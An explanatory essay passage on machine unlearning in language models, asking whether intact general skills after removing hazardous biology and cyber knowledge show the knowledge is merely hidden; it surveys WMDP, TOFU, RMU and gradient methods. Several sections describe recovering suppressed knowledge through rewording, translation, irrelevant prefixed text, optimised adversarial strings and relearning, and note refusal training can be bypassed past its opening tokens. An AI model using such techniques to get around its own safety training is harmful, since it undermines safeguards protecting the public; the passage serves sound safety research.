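# Is suppression without capability loss evidence that the capability is still there?

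## What it would mean for a suppressed capability to be still there

Machine unlearning is extra training meant to make a finished AI model lose chosen knowledge while keeping its other abilities. It was first used to meet privacy law and requests to delete personal data, and safety researchers later applied it to dangerous knowledge that large language models pick up from their training text, such as how to work with pathogens or break into computer networks. Li, Pan and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to lose its knowledge of biological and cyber attacks. Its accuracy on their multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its cybersecurity score fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of general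 knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Anyone who wants to use the model will welcome the steady MMLU score, but it makes many researchers suspicious. They infer that because the model's general skills are intact, the training must have hidden the dangerous capability rather than removed it.

Li and colleagues interpret the same result the opposite way. On their view, an unlearned model lacks the hazardous knowledge, so even a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its safety training) could not extract it. More recent statements are cautious. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes unlearning as a way to suppress capabilities in high-risk domains, and lists more robust removal as something researchers still have to work on. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "still there" means. The literature uses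 the idea in at least four ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

### Weights, activations and the tests

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its weights are the billions of numbers that define the function. Training sets them, and they stay the same while people use the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, layer by layer, as it turns a particular input into an output. They differ for every input and are not kept afterward. Any knowledge that persists between conversations must therefore be in the weights, and the activations show at most which part of that knowledge the model uses for a given question.

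Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text. Most unlearning is fine-tuning on two sets of text, a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material on which its behavior should not change. For Zephyr-7B, the forget set consisted of biology papers and of security documents from the code-sharing site GitHub, and the retain set consisted of Wikipedia articles.

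WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has about 4,000 four-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A public list of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard, so the question writers asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. They held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for the more hazardous knowledge. MMLU uses the same four-choice format for ordinary subjects, from college biology to computer security.

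The benchmark in *TOFU* (2024) uses invented facts instead of real knowledge. GPT-4 wrote biographies of fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers for each. The standard version has 200 authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10%, called the forget set. Since the authors appear nowhere else, training a second model in the same way without the forget set takes little compute. This reference model shows how a model behaves when it never learned the facts. WMDP has no such reference model, because knowledge of virology is scattered through the model's original training text, and repeating that training without it would take a lot of compute.

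### Three ways to lower a score

Refusal training is the most familiar way to suppress a capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of data for it: sample answers that decline a harmful request, which the model learns to imitate, and pairs of answers with the harmless one labeled as better. The paper also cites evidence that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of the reply, so an attacker who gets the model past its opening words may get the rest of the harmful answer.

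Gradient difference works on the knowledge more directly. Ordinary training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the model gives low probability to the text it should have produced. Gradient difference reverses this for the forget set and keeps it for the retain set. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give its loss as

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

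where α sets how strongly the retain set counts. Minimising L makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and holds it steady on the rest. At α = 0 the method becomes plain gradient ascent, and nothing protects the other skills. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, tried gradient ascent on Zephyr-7B. It brought the average WMDP score down to 24.5%, which is guessing, but it took MMLU from 60.8% to 24.3%, which is guessing too. In their hands gradient difference did hardly better, with an MMLU score of 27.1%. The balance is evidently delicate, since Deeb and Roger did find settings for another model that cut forget-set accuracy and cost no more than 5% of retain accuracy.

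RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) works on the model's activations rather than its answers. The Zephyr-7B result came from an early version of it. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison. On hazardous text, the training pushes the activations at one chosen layer away from their original values. The early version pushed them along a direction meant to represent a novice's view of the subject, while later versions push them towards a random vector. On harmless text, the training penalises any departure from the frozen copy's activations. Li and colleagues found that changing the weights of only three layers was enough. The rest of the network is unchanged, so it is easy to suspect that the capability is still there.

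Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort such methods by intention in *SoK*, a survey of the field. They class gradient ascent and its variants as methods meant to remove knowledge, and RMU as a method meant only to control how the model uses knowledge that may remain, although Li and colleagues had presented RMU as removal. The intention may not matter much, because the survey also reports findings that methods built for removal often behave like suppression.

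### Four meanings of "gone"

In the weakest sense, a capability is gone if the model gives no correct answers on ordinary tests. WMDP and most published evaluations measure this. It is easy to check and is enough for some purposes, but a model can fail to answer for many reasons other than not knowing the answer.

Deeb and Roger propose a much stricter standard, which concerns the weights and not the output. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948. Now imagine a world in which it was 1949, with every training document changed to match, and suppose a developer trains and then unlearns a model in each world. If the unlearning worked, the two final models should not differ in any predictable way. Random variation between training runs is fine, but nothing in the weights may depend on the answer. Formally, with θ for the trained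 weights, U for the unlearning process and Y for the answer, the condition is

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Zero means that someone who studied the unlearned weights for as long as they liked would still do no better than a coin toss. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge, which is why the example sets 1948 against 1949 and not against the Middle Ages.

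By this standard, a model can retain information even when it fails every test of it. Suppose gradient ascent pushes the probability of "1948" down so hard that the model now answers "1949" every time. It scores zero on the question. But in the other world the same procedure would have pushed down "1949", so anyone who knows the procedure can infer the right answer from the wrong one, which means the model still contains the information. Nobody can observe both worlds, so Deeb and Roger had to estimate the remaining information indirectly, by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others.

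In a third tradition, which comes from privacy, forgetting data means ending up with the model one would have had without it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that only this should be called "machine unlearning". Let D be the training data, F the forget set and R what is left of D without F. Training involves chance, so each dataset yields a distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of unlearned models to be identical to that of models trained from scratch on R. Approximate unlearning allows the two to differ by up to a stated tolerance. The standard covers everything the model learned from F, including any general skill F contributed to. It is also very hard to meet. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, surveyed three families of methods up to mid-2026 and found none that met it.

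In one of Wang and colleagues' TOFU results, an unlearned model nearly matches the reference model on answer score but fails the test of equivalence. They made a small model, Phi-1.5B, forget 5% of the invented authors, and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how much their wording overlapped with the true ones. The original model scored 0.93. After unlearning it scored 0.44, close to the 0.43 of the reference model, which was never trained on these authors. TOFU's own test compares how much probability the two models give to the correct answer relative to wrong ones, to check whether the two sets of values could plausibly have come from the same source. The p-value was about one in ten million, so they almost certainly did not.

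That failure could mean that traces of the authors survive in the model, but it could equally mean that the unlearning did some odd damage that a merely ignorant model would not have. Failing to match a reference model therefore does not, on its own, prove that the knowledge is still there. As the 0.43 shows, a model that has never heard of an author still produces something that partly overlaps with the truth, so a score of zero would have been a sign of suppression rather than ignorance.

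Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets a more practical standard. Its "gold standard" for removing a capability is that restoring it should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. People can measure this at least roughly, and an attacker with a copy of the weights would care about it. The standard can also be met by degrees, and the paper counts partial progress as useful, especially for models whose weights the developer keeps private.

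However, a capability can be hard to restore even if the information behind it is still in the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes what a model shows on release from how readily later training can give it a forbidden capability, and finds that models that had stopped giving the answers could still acquire the capability through training. It proposes pushing parts of the network into a range where the signals that drive learning become faint. Such a defence might make a capability hard to restore whether or not the old information had left the weights.

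Suppression is a change after which a model no longer shows a capability on ordinary tests, whatever remains in its weights. Removal is a change after which the weights no longer contain the information behind the capability, so regaining it takes about as much training as learning it for the first time. The loss of information comes first in this definition, and the need for retraining follows from it. If a model regains the capability with much less training than a model that never had it would need, that is good evidence that the information is still there. Needing as much training is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a developer may have made relearning hard without removing the information.

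### What the model could do if it tried

All of this assumes that a model can have a capability without showing it. Philosophers have long said the same of people. For example, a pianist does not lose the ability to play when someone locks the piano. Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to language models in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, on their account, a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it would reliably succeed if it tried. These conditions include things like how the user words the prompt.

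A model counts as "trying" to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output. The word doesn't imply inner effort. A simple test is to vary the question. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, the answer should change, but if the original question is only reworded, the answer should stay the same. A model instructed to say "57" whatever the question is would fail this test, even though 57 is the correct answer to 23 + 34.

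On this account, refusal training mostly leaves capabilities where they were. It makes the model try less often but has little effect on what happens when it does try. Harding and Sharadin admit that an extreme case is awkward for the account. If refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to try, most people would want to say that the ability was gone, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest requiring that some output the model is likely to produce would lead to success.

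On this account, how a model fails also matters. A wrong answer counts against the capability if it is a genuine attempt, meaning that it changes sensibly as the question changes. Gibberish counts for very little because it isn't an attempt. A WMDP score doesn't distinguish between the two, since the scoring takes whichever of the four letters the model rates most probable.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and weights, so if a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, the success strictly speaking belongs to a different model. But if the fine-tuning took very little computing compared with the original training, they accept the success as indirect evidence that the ability was already there. Safety work tends to use "capability" more broadly. In its paper, Google DeepMind argues that evaluations should capture whatever a motivated bad actor could get out of a model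 by prompting, fine-tuning or using more computing on each answer. The broader sense is better for judging hazard, because someone who steals the weights can use the retrained model whether or not it counts as the same one. In this sense, a capability is what a model can do under some realistic way of using or adapting it, even if it doesn't do so when asked normally.

But the two papers use different baselines for what counts as a small amount of training, and Google DeepMind's is the safer one. Almost any small piece of knowledge takes little compute to teach compared with training the whole model. A capable model could be taught the life of a single invented TOFU author with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, and this wouldn't show that it already knew about the author.

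## When intact general skills count as evidence

When an unlearned model fails questions about dangerous biology, the knowledge may be hidden (still in its weights) or removed. We would expect the failure in both cases, so it doesn't favour either explanation. The suspicion that the knowledge is hidden is based on the model's intact general skills, but these support it only if they are more likely when the knowledge is hidden than when it is removed.

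Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

P(hidden | intact) / P(removed | intact) = [P(hidden) / P(removed)] × [P(intact | hidden) / P(intact | removed)]

The left side is the odds of "hidden" after seeing the general scores. The first bracket is the odds before seeing them, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of "hidden", and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

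Suppose, using made-up numbers, that knowledge has been suppressed in 100 unlearned models and removed from another 100. If general skills survive in 90% of the suppressed models and 30% of the others, then 90 suppressed models and 30 of the others pass a test of general skills. A model that passes therefore still has the knowledge with probability 90/120, or 75%. If general skills also survive removal 90% of the time, 90 of each kind pass and the probability stays at 50%. Suppression is equally harmless to general skills in both cases, so intact skills are evidence of suppression only if removal damages them more often.

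The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. A researcher who has watched many unlearning methods fail might start out 80% confident that the capability is hidden. That suspicion may well be justified, but if the likelihood ratio is 1, a steady MMLU score should leave the researcher's confidence at 80%.

### Why removal might be costly

The case for a high ratio starts from entanglement, which is how much the targeted knowledge and other skills depend on the same training data or the same parts of the model. If a model's knowledge of virology and medicine relies on the same weights, deleting the virology should also damage the medicine, which researchers call collateral loss. Hiding the virology might need only a small change near the output, which would leave the shared weights alone.

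*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) works out when a single training step must cause collateral loss. Let g_r be the gradient of the retain loss, meaning the direction in which a change to the weights raises that loss fastest, and let Δw be the change that the step makes. To a first approximation, the step does no harm to the retained skills if

g_r · Δw ≤ 0

The paper proves that beyond a certain level of difficulty, no step can both meet this condition and achieve a required amount of forgetting. The extreme case is a forget set identical to the retain set. Requiring more forgetting per step also makes the two conditions harder to satisfy together.

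In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested the effect of entanglement by training six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. In every layer they reserved a few components for biology, and for part of the training they let biology articles change only those components. That part ranged from none of the training in one model to all of it in another, so the models separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. The researchers then applied three unlearning methods and compared the models at the same level of forgetting. Under RMU and a variant of gradient difference, the models with the most separate biology suffered about a quarter as much damage on other subjects as the most entangled model. Under the third method, which trains on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as it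 can from their original values, the advantage was only 1.3-fold, and the error ranges overlapped.

This is good evidence that entanglement causes collateral loss. It is weaker evidence for a high likelihood ratio, because RMU showed the effect too, and Ren and colleagues' survey classifies RMU as a way of controlling knowledge rather than removing it. If entanglement means that hiding knowledge also damages other skills, both probabilities in the ratio fall, and the ratio depends on which falls further. Removal may do more damage than hiding, since RMU's losses on other subjects were about a hundred times smaller than those of the method that drives the weights away from their old values. But this is only a hint, because the experiment did not test which models still held the biology.

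Yoon and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their definition of unlearning, which requires the unlearned model to be like a reference model trained without the forget set. If the forget set improved a broader skill, which they call a derived capability, the reference model would be worse at that skill, so the unlearned model has to be worse at it too. In their example, a developer trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by another company's model, and later has to make it unlearn that data. The data may have made the model better at mathematics in general, so failing every problem in the dataset isn't enough to show that the developer has complied. If the model still solves unfamiliar hard problems that the reference model can't, the data still influences it, and the intact skill is a sign that the unlearning failed.

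The argument is sound, but it concerns everything the model learned from the data, which is broader than the dangerous information. A model might learn some general protein chemistry from virology papers, and unlearning might then remove every fact about making a virus more transmissible but leave the chemistry. The unlearning would have failed by Yoon and colleagues' standard, though it may have achieved what someone worried about biological weapons wants.

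### Comparing the loss with a reference model

Yoon and colleagues recommend judging retained skills against the reference model. That gives a sharper test than whether the general skills are intact. For any skill, let S₀ be the original model's score, S_ref the reference model's and S_u the unlearned model's. The suspicious result is

S₀ − S_u < S₀ − S_ref

by more than chance variation between training runs would explain. In words, the unlearned model has lost less of the skill than a model that never saw the data would lack. If the reference model is just as good at the skill as the original, both explanations predict no loss, and finding no loss is uninformative.

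The reference model falls further short on skills closer to the target. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. These models predicted text about culture, geography and history slightly better than a model trained on everything, because the same amount of training was spread over fewer subjects, but they did worse on medicine, chemistry and earth science. Unchanged knowledge of medicine might therefore be evidence that an unlearned model retains its knowledge of biology, but unchanged knowledge of history is not.

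MMLU is too coarse a test for this purpose. It covers more than fifty subjects, most of them far from virology or hacking, so a thirty-point fall in one subject would lower the average by only about half a point. Li and colleagues also reported Zephyr-7B's results by subject. Its scores held up in college biology and college computer science but fell steeply in virology and computer security. If the virology and computer security scores had also held up, the case that the capability was hidden rather than removed would have been much stronger.

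Close skills are also informative because developers often don't train the model to keep them. Li and colleagues prepared retain sets on ordinary biology and security, but they found that unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia text, which did not reteach what they wanted the model to lose. Their training therefore did nothing to maintain the virology score. If a developer does train on closely related material, a surviving skill may be one the developer retaught, and the comparison with the reference model is much weaker evidence.

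It would be tempting to read the fall in virology as proof of removal, but some unlearning methods do more damage near the target than removal requires. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made image classifiers forget some of their training images and compared them with classifiers retrained from scratch without those images. Gradient ascent, and training on random labels, both harmed the remaining images more than retraining did, and the harm was greatest for images most like the forgotten ones. They also derived the pattern for gradient ascent in a simple linear model. If x_f is the forgotten example and x_q one that the model should keep, the extra squared error on x_q is, apart from a small remainder, proportional to

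⟨x_q, x_f⟩²

The inner product inside the square measures how closely the directions of the two examples align, so the damage is very small for an unrelated example and large for a closely related one. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) finds the same pattern in a language model, whose answers to retained questions changed most when the questions were closest to the forget set.

The comparison is therefore more informative when a closely related skill survives better than it would in the reference model, because some influence of the data then probably remains. If the skill falls further than in the reference model, the training did extra damage, and the dangerous knowledge could be hidden or gone.

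### What a developer fixes in advance

Researchers do more than observe general skills after unlearning. They train the model to keep those skills, through the retain loss in gradient difference and RMU, and then adjust the settings until the general scores are good.

RMU's results depend heavily on how it is tuned. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) reports that most settings of RMU either left the model unaffected or seriously harmed it. It tested retain-loss weights from 1 to 10,000 on Llama-3 8B and chose 1,000. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compares RMU with a rival method on a model that handles images and text. RMU wins clearly at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but the rival wins by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. Without tuning, many settings made the model forget the retain set as thoroughly as the forget set.

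Researchers often decide beforehand how much loss to allow. Deeb and Roger cap the loss of retain accuracy at 5% in their main results. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) allows a drop of 10% for one model and 5% for another.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, go furthest. After unlearning, they blend the new weights θ with the original weights θ_ref:

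(1 − α) θ_ref + α θ

The blended model is the unlearned model at α = 1 and the original at α = 0. They choose the largest α that keeps performance on the retained material above a chosen share of its original level. Because this sets the general score in advance, only the score on the forget set is informative. In one TOFU test on Llama-2-7B, they measured how readily a model completes an answer from its opening words, with 1 as the most readily. Plain gradient ascent had brought this score close to zero on both the forget set and the retain set. After blending, the retain score was back to 0.78, against 0.83 in the original model. The forget score was back to 0.70, against 0.77 in the original, so gradient ascent had caused very little forgetting once the other skills had to be preserved.

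Suppose a developer would have kept adjusting until the general tests came out well, whether the dangerous knowledge was hidden or removed, and would have succeeded either way. Then P(intact | hidden) and P(intact | removed) are both close to 1, and so is the likelihood ratio. In that case, intact general skills are little evidence of whether the knowledge is still there.

Intact general skills do suggest hiding if the developer could not have found any setting that removed the knowledge and spared those skills. In the same way, a warm room does suggest June if the heating is too weak for January. The ratio should use the probabilities that the whole search succeeds, not the probabilities that a single setting does, so it would help if papers reported how many settings failed, and how, as well as the one that worked.

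### Choosing among many methods

Picking the best of many methods is different from tuning one until it passes. Suppression hides knowledge in some of the 200 models in the earlier example, and 90% of those pass the general tests, compared with 30% of the others. If a developer keeps only the models that pass, 90 hiding models and 30 others remain, so each remaining model has a 75% chance of hiding something, the same as before. Deliberate selection does not cancel the evidence here, because the developer has only discarded models without changing any. The same holds within a single method if its gentle settings hide knowledge and its harsh ones remove it.

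This kind of selection probably affects the whole field. Few people adopt a method that ruins a model's general skills, so the methods in common use tend to be ones that leave those skills intact. If methods that hide a capability do this more often than methods that remove it, selection will have favoured hiding, even if every designer was aiming at removal. It will have favoured neither if both kinds leave general skills intact equally often.

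The evidence is mixed. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three language models and found it hard for any of them to remove knowledge well, resist attempts to recover it and preserve the model's reasoning ability all at once. On direct questions to Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, RMU cut accuracy on the forgotten facts by only 22%. The selection argument depends on this kind of trade-off, because a developer who insists on intact general skills will have to give up something else.

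But a model can keep a high general score without recalling much of what it was meant to forget. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tests methods on invented private profiles with pictures. An existing method, ASU, and the paper's own method, FPD, both preserved the model's general understanding of images, with scores of 0.70 and 0.73 in one test. On questions about the pictures in the forget set, where 1 would mean full recall of the private details, the model scored 0.63 after ASU and 0.09 after FPD. The general scores alone would hardly have shown this difference.

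Some papers also report lasting forgetting with little loss of general skill. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces a method called JensUn, which scored 0.53 on a comparison of general answer quality where 0.5 is ideal, and further training mostly did not bring back the forgotten answers. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a similar combination for a method that alters the less prominent directions in a model's activations. Resistance to retraining is only moderate evidence that a capability has been removed. But when the candidates include methods like these, choosing by general score doesn't necessarily favour methods that hide the capability shallowly.

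### Whether lost general skills show removal

If general skills stay intact in 90% of the models that hide the dangerous knowledge and 30% of those that have lost it, as in the example, then they suffer in 10% and 70% respectively. Starting from even odds, a model with damaged general skills would have lost the knowledge with probability 70/80, or 87.5%. Badly damaged models should then be the best place to look for real removal.

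General skills do not always stay intact after unlearning. When Li and colleagues tried an older method, LLMU, on Zephyr-7B, the model lost 13 points on MMLU but only 6 on hazardous biology. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Zephyr's perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 7.9 to above two billion after LLMU training on the biology material.

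A model can suffer this kind of damage even when it has nothing to forget. *Confess What You Know* (2026) applied gradient ascent to material that a model had never learned, and this severely degraded the model's general performance. This happened because the weight changes for unfamiliar text overlapped in direction with the ones that affect retained skills, far more than the changes for forgetting a memorised fact about one person. To forget such a fact, a model can mostly change weights that matter little elsewhere.

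Even a very poor score on the forget set can come from damage to the model. Wybitul and colleagues stopped their unlearning runs once a model predicted biology text slightly worse than a model trained without biology, because they reasoned that a worse score would reflect a degraded model and not further removal. Deeb and Roger continued unlearning until accuracy on the retain set had collapsed, and retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

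These results also weaken the original inference. A clumsy attempt at suppression can badly damage a model's general skills and still leave the knowledge in its weights, so for an untuned method, P(intact | hidden) may be well below the example's 0.9. Tuning can raise it, but also raises P(intact | removed) wherever removal without much harm is possible. The ratio of the two is therefore high only if tuning usually preserves general skills when the method hides the knowledge and usually fails to when the method removes it.

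### What would settle the ratio

To estimate the two probabilities, researchers need models whose state they already know; running additional general benchmarks won't be enough. They can estimate P(intact | hidden), the share of models that keep their general skills while the knowledge is certainly there, from models built to hide something. They can use models trained without the dangerous material to measure the general skills to expect when the knowledge is certainly absent. To estimate P(intact | removed) for unlearning itself, they also need finished models from which training removed the knowledge, because removing knowledge may harm general skills more than never learning it. The comparison is fair only if the models are similar in size and amount of training, and developers put equal effort into tuning them.

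Other tests look for the knowledge directly, and each has its own likelihood ratio. If a suppressed model answers correctly once someone rewords the question, that is evidence of the knowledge to the extent that a model without it would have answered wrongly. With four options, a model that guesses will be right a quarter of the time. A probe is a small model trained to read information from another model's activations. A probe that recovers the answers is good evidence only if it fails on a reference model, because otherwise it may have learned them from its own training data. Retraining tests need the same comparison. Failure in any of these tests is weaker evidence than success, because the rewording, probe or retraining may have been poor.

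## Asking for the suppressed knowledge in other ways

The simplest way to look for hidden knowledge is to leave the weights alone and ask the model again in other words. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, did this with TOFU's invented authors. The group works at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research publicised the results in November 2026 under the title *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

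They trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these, SPUL and ICUL, only add material to the prompt, so the facts certainly stay in the weights. The other four (RMU, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO) fine-tune the model, the last three by training it to avoid the true answers.

The standard measure, Forget Quality, is the p-value from TOFU's test comparing the unlearned model with a reference model. A value near 1 means the test found almost no difference between the two, not that nearly all the facts were forgotten. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO scored between 0.919 and 0.999, whether the task was to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. SPUL and ICUL fell below 0.01 at 20 authors, and the researchers left them out of the next stage.

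That stage used 40 questions about two authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight general styles, such as role-play or a passage to complete, and tried again when an attempt failed. A third model, the judge, compared each reply with the true answer and scored its leakage from 0 to 1. A score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget Quality, 2 authors | Adversarial tests with a leak |
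|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | n/a | 87.5% |

At face value, unlearning barely protected the facts. How credible that is depends on what the judge counted as a leak and how often it would have counted a leak from a model that lacked the facts.

### What counted as a leak

One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. Two of the three disagreements were wrong answers that the judge had counted as leaks. For example, when asked about the jobs of an author's parents, a florist and a game developer, the model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and this scored 0.739. The third was a true disclosure that the judge missed, scoring it 0.190.

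Ten hand-picked replies can't give the judge's error rate, but a score of 0.739 for a completely wrong answer is a clear mistake. Across all 1,280 replies, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.924 with a measure of word overlap. Gupta and colleagues take this as support for the judge, but we would also expect a high correlation if the judge rewarded the right sort of sentence with the wrong facts in it.

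In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) designed the search procedure that the study follows, but they scored replies more strictly and did not count those scoring around 0.8 as leaks. On TOFU, they found leaks for 0% to 4.75% of plain questions, depending on the unlearning method, and for 8.25% to 60% after a long search. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the study's more lenient scoring may well account for a good part of its 72.8% to 84.3%.

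Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven other languages, without the adversarial framing. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked, counting a reply as a leak if its word overlap with the true answer exceeded 0.3. There is no matching figure for the model before unlearning, so the low rate could reflect either forgetting or a small model's poor performance in other languages. The leak rate was the same under all four methods in German (10%) and in Spanish (5%), which is consistent with a few questions being guessable by any of the models.

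### What a model that never saw the authors would score

Forget Quality requires a reference model, so a suitable one existed, but the study did not put it through the adversarial tests. Without that control, a lucky guess counts as a leak. If L_u is the unlearned model's leak rate, L_0 the original model's and L_ref the reference model's, a rough estimate of how much of the leakage survived unlearning is

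(L_u − L_ref) / (L_0 − L_ref)

For NPO, L_u is 72.8% and L_0 is 87.5%. If the reference model leaked in 10% of the tests, the result would be 81%, and NPO would have achieved very little. If it leaked in 70% of them, the result would be 16%, and NPO would have removed most of what the test can detect. Both values of L_ref are hypothetical, and the published numbers don't show which is closer to the true value.

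There are reasons to expect a value well above zero. The paper's main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace as Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the surname. Another leak in the hand-checked sample is that he is male. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) includes a model retrained without this author. When asked about his literary prize, together with a question about another author, it replied that he was associated with several French-language awards. The reply's word overlap with the true answer, which names the Prix Goncourt, was 0.41, compared with 0.72 for the original model. However, the retrained model's reply and the true answer had no run of four words in common.

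The invented biographies also resemble one another. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors. Its accuracy rose on questions about authors it had never seen. A reference model trained on all but two of the authors would have the same advantage on questions about those two, and so would a model that had truly forgotten them.

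The search itself can add to the score. Every retry gives a guessing model another chance, and in Rybak and colleagues' procedure the model that writes the questions sees the true answer, so a hint could slip in. Feng and colleagues worked out how much a prompt might carry in an attack that adds a computer-optimised string of 100 tokens to each WMDP biology question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can hold

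100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The test has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, and the attack reached about 55% accuracy. Writing down that many answers takes about

1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

This shows only that the answers would fit in the string. The researchers therefore optimised a string on a model they had overtrained on the test questions, then gave the string to the ordinary version of that model. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had suppressed anything in the ordinary model, so the gain cannot come from recovering suppressed knowledge.

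Running the control is practical, at least on TOFU. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests an attack that uses a model's replies to identify which questions concern forgotten authors. The attack did no better than chance on retrained models of three sizes, as it should, since these models had never been trained on those authors. Yoon and colleagues likewise recommend comparing the unlearned model's answers to reworded and adversarial questions with those of a stated reference model.

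Even without a control, some of the replies in Gupta and colleagues' study can't be luck. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how one author's parents had shaped his writing, though the question contained none of the details. Two of the AltPO replies in the hand-checked sample also repeat the training answer exactly. Those two models clearly kept some of what they were meant to lose. RMU has the highest leak rate of the four models but the weakest examples. Of its three replies in the sample, two described an invented author as an expert on computer programming, and the third was a generality that could almost be inferred from the question.

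### Hazardous biology, method by method

WMDP has no reference model, but its questions have four choices, so blind guessing should score about 25%. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, used its biology questions to compare eight unlearning methods. They reworded the questions, translated them, or put irrelevant text in front of them.

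One method, ELM, clearly failed. It had lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 66.5% to about 30%, but adding irrelevant text in another language raised it to 57.3%. The same technique raised the scores of ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3 to between 47% and 59%. The added text contained no biology and was not tuned to the answers, so it could hardly have taught the model anything. The recovery is therefore much better evidence that the model retained the knowledge than a leak rate without a control would be.

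The other seven methods held up. Jang and colleagues judged that three of them (RMU, PB&J and RR) had also preserved the model's general skills, while the other four, including gradient difference, had damaged them. They suspect that this damage partly explains why those four resisted. The one method that leaked was therefore among the four judged to have preserved general skills. This slightly supports the suspicion that intact skills go with hidden knowledge, but eight methods are very few and the two groups are not clearly separated. The general test had only 100 questions, and RMU's 53% on Llama 3 is closer to the 50% of TAR, one of the "damaged" methods, than to PB&J's 61%.

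Jang and colleagues also argue that the format of the answers explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with the optimised string, which brought accuracy to 53.9% when they scored the model's choice of letter but only 26.3% when they scored its written answer.

The largest gain reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) has this weakness. The study tested LLMU and RMU with translations, rewordings and worked examples, and reported that accuracy rose by as much as 1,750%. That rise was from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity questions, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing. After LLMU, the Llama 3 model usually failed to give any of the four answer letters, which was scored as wrong. Translating the questions mainly got it to answer more often.

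In the same study, the model's accuracy on the translated questions it did answer is more telling. It was 46.8%, compared with 46.6% for the original model. The model answered fewer than half of the translated questions, possibly the easier ones, but the result still suggests that it retains the knowledge and seldom produces a usable answer. LLMU also damaged Llama 3's general skills, lowering its MMLU score from 65.1% to 51.2% in one comparison.

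### When no question works

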